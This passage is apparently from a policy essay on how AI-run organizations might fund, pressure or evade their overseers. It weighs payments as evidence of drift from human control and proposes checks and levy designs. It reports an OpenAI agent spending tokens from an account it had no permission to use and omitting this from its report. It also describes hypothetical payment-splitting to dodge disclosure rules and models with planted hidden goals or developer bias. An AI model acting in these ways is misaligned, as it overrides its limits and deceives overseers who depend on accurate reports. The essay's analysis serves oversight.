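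Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice changes they dislike, organize against them and fight over them, so he doubts that society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Events in October 2026 partly support him. The day after Anthropic told officials about the visa applications, the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force ordered AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. But its statement included no penalties, and most of the applications were already more than a year old.

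Jedlička's objection makes drift away from human control seem less inevitable, but it doesn't make the funding of overseers less important. Overseers are one of the main ways public opposition leads to action against a company. If overseers became reluctant to act, the opposition he expects would have less effect.

A human at the top of the company may not help much either. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that directors may rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust, whether human or algorithmic. It adds that if AI tools became more capable than human tax specialists, directors could probably meet their duties without asking a person to check the work. The director responsible for a company could therefore be unaware of a particular payment.

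### How much can a payment reveal?

An organization has drifted from human direction if its AI systems pursue ends that the people with authority over it didn't choose and wouldn't accept. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of drift after observing a payment equal the previous odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times likelier the payment is if the organization has drifted than if it hasn't.

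In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI-run organizations, 50 (5 percent) have drifted. If the law requires all of them to pay a fee and they all do, the chance that any one payer has drifted is still 5 percent, so payment has a likelihood ratio of 1 regardless of the size of the fee.

Suppose an overseer publishes an adverse finding and the organization responds with a grant that nobody requested. If 20 percent of drifted organizations would do this and 2 percent of the others would, overseers would receive 10 grants from drifted organizations and 19 from the others. The chance that a given grant came from a drifted organization is 10 in 29, or about 34 percent. That justifies an investigation, but the innocent explanation is still more likely.

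This result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows:

| Share of organizations that have drifted | Payment equally likely either way | 3 times likelier under drift | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |

Two people who see the same grant could reasonably put the chance of drift at 3 percent and 88 percent. Records from human companies would help only a little in estimating the likelihood ratio. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents are less predictable than employees because they don't make decisions the way people do. For example, an agent instructed to support safety research might send money to an overseer just after a harsh report because the report was the last thing it processed, whereas a human manager would recognize that the timing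 looked suspicious.

More evidence can change the result. Suppose the overseer finds meeting minutes showing that a human director proposed the grant, and such minutes are five times as likely if the organization hasn't drifted as if it has. The combined ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the chance of drift falls to about 10 percent. Ratios can be multiplied this way only if each piece of evidence adds something new. A late payment and a hidden payment shouldn't count separately if both result from a slow charity that handles the firm's donations.

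The absence of a suspicious grant is weak evidence that an organization hasn't drifted. On the same assumptions, it lowers the probability of drift only from 5 percent to 4.1 percent, because most drifted organizations wouldn't make such a grant anyway. A capable organization might also learn which payments attract attention and avoid them.

Drift is also separate from capture. A company under firm human control can corrupt its overseer, as people have done without AI, and an organization that has drifted can pay a compulsory fee without influencing its overseer.

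### Signs worth checking

The table ranks six signs of drift from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgment, since there are no data on drifted organizations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| No human approved the funding | The AI had a budget for small routine purchases | Compare bank records with written spending limits, and ask the responsible manager what the payment was for |
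| A threat to withdraw money over a finding | The firm is cutting costs or thinks the work is poor | See whether it cut similar spending elsewhere, and whether the threat ends if the finding changes |
| Payment through an intermediary | A pooled fund keeps donors away from the overseer | Find out whether the overseer's staff know who paid, and whether the payer can direct the money |
| Payment close to a decision | The firm always pays at that time of year | Compare the date with earlier years, and find out when the firm approved the payment |
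| A growing share of the overseer's income | The firm is growing or other payers have left | Compare its share of income with its share of the industry |
| Voluntary money | The firm wants competent oversight | See whether it would commit the money for several years with no right to withdraw it |

Missing approval comes first because it bears directly on whether people control the organization. In June 2026 an OpenAI model needed tokens to finish a task on a cryptocurrency test network. It spent some from an account it had no permission to use, then left their source out of its final report. The tokens had no monetary value, but OpenAI didn't discover the incident until September 25, almost three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. An overseer should therefore check payment records directly instead of relying on an AI's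 summary.

The timing of a donation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company other than OpenAI that is also led by Sam Altman gave $5 million to Trump's super PAC. Nine days later Trump ended the Biden administration's AI policies, including a planned rule that would have made AI companies report their experiments (The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*). But six months earlier the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump might well have done the same without the money.

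Voluntary funding comes last because many honest motives could explain it. By July 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety standards. By itself, the donation is consistent both with Anthropic's statement that its concern about safety is authentic and with its critics' claim that it wants regulation to hold back competitors, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

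Most of these checks require the payer's internal records, which an overseer may have no right to see. Two legal researchers quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* said that, as far as they knew, outsiders examined the Hugging Face breach only with OpenAI's consent.

### Speed and shared models

An AI-run organization could act much faster than its overseer. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* describes a hypothetical one that buys large stakes in a dozen companies by noon and trades illegally on what it learns, before the authorities can intervene. A less dramatic risk is that an AI could avoid disclosure rules when funding its overseer. If the overseer must disclose gifts above $1,000, the AI could send it $500,000 in a thousand payments of $500. People also split payments for this reason, but it takes them more work.

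*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests the British government may want to require human approval for certain kinds of action by AI agents. This possible safeguard works only if there are few enough actions to review. A manager who spent one minute on each of 500 daily payments would need more than eight hours. A ban on voluntary payments to an overseer while it has an open case against the firm would be easier to enforce, and it would work however fast the AI made payments.

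Many organizations may also run on the same model. If 60 of an overseer's 100 equal voluntary payers use one model, and that model responds to a harsh report by stopping payment, the overseer could lose 60 percent of its income at once without any coordination among the firms. The number of payers would make that income look more secure than it was.

Shared models make the probabilities harder to interpret too. A 5 percent chance of drift could mean that about three of the 60 firms have drifted. If the cause is a flaw in the model, it could instead mean a 5 percent chance that all 60 have. Sixty grants from copies of one model may also be little more evidence than a single grant. Copies with different instructions and owners might behave differently, though. A researcher could test this by giving the copies the same adverse finding under many sets of company instructions and counting how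 often they respond alike.

### When the developer's AI works for the overseer

An overseer could depend on a developer without receiving any money, by using the developer's AI to read documents, search records and draft reports. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe how American government offices increasingly rely on a few developers' models for research and memos. A slight bias in which facts a model puts first would matter little in one memo but could have a large effect across thousands of offices.

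They worry mainly that the executive branch could get developers to build models with a hidden loyalty to officials. They expect the government to look for models that favour their developers, because it has strong reasons to. A private evaluator with a small budget may be less able to do so. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, and auditors found it only when they had access to the model's parameters and training data. Most outside auditors can only ask the model questions.

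According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), there seems to be no evidence that evaluators treat a developer more leniently because they use its AI, though most organizations behind the leading tests already have some tie to the systems they evaluate.

This arrangement resembles a secondment, except that the developer can change, retire or reprice the AI at any time. The overseer's accounts may also understate its dependence on the AI. Suppose an evaluator has 10 staff and uses $200,000 of AI services a year. Without those services, it would need 15 more people to do the same work. At $500,000 each, the extra staff would cost $7.5 million a year, more than 37 times the amount in the accounts.

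The evaluator could test for favouritism by planting faults in safety reports and giving the model two versions that differ only in the developer's name. If the model found 80 of 100 faults when the reports named a rival and 65 when they named its own developer, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A model that recognized the test might behave better than usual, so people should also recheck a random sample of its real work.

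Using a competitor's model could replace one bias with another. The evaluator could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where the developer couldn't change or withdraw it, but any bias from training would remain. Avoiding AI altogether would be worse if it left a handful of people to read the records of thousands of agents.

### Should AI-run firms have to pay?

One could reply that AI-run firms should finance their overseers, as banks and drug companies do. The usual arguments for a mandatory levy would apply to them too. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, partly to subsidize human participation in important sectors.

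They also explain the risk of such a tax. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them, and the same could happen to a government that lived on AI revenue. A levy to fund one overseer would be too small to change whom the government as a whole depends on.

A more immediate concern is that the overseer could have a financial interest in the growth of the firms it might need to restrain, even if none of them could withhold a payment. Suppose it receives 0.1 percent of the revenue of AI-run firms, which totals $100 billion a year. Its budget would be $100 million, and banning an activity that brings in a fifth of the firms' revenue would cut that budget by $20 million.

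Under a better levy, elected officials would set the overseer's budget and the firms would split the cost. A ban would then change each firm's share but not the total. This still fails if most of the firms shrink or close at once, which is more likely when they run on the same AI model. Taxpayers could cover a fixed part of the budget, and the overseer could keep a year's spending in reserve, so it can afford to shut down most of the firms that fund it.
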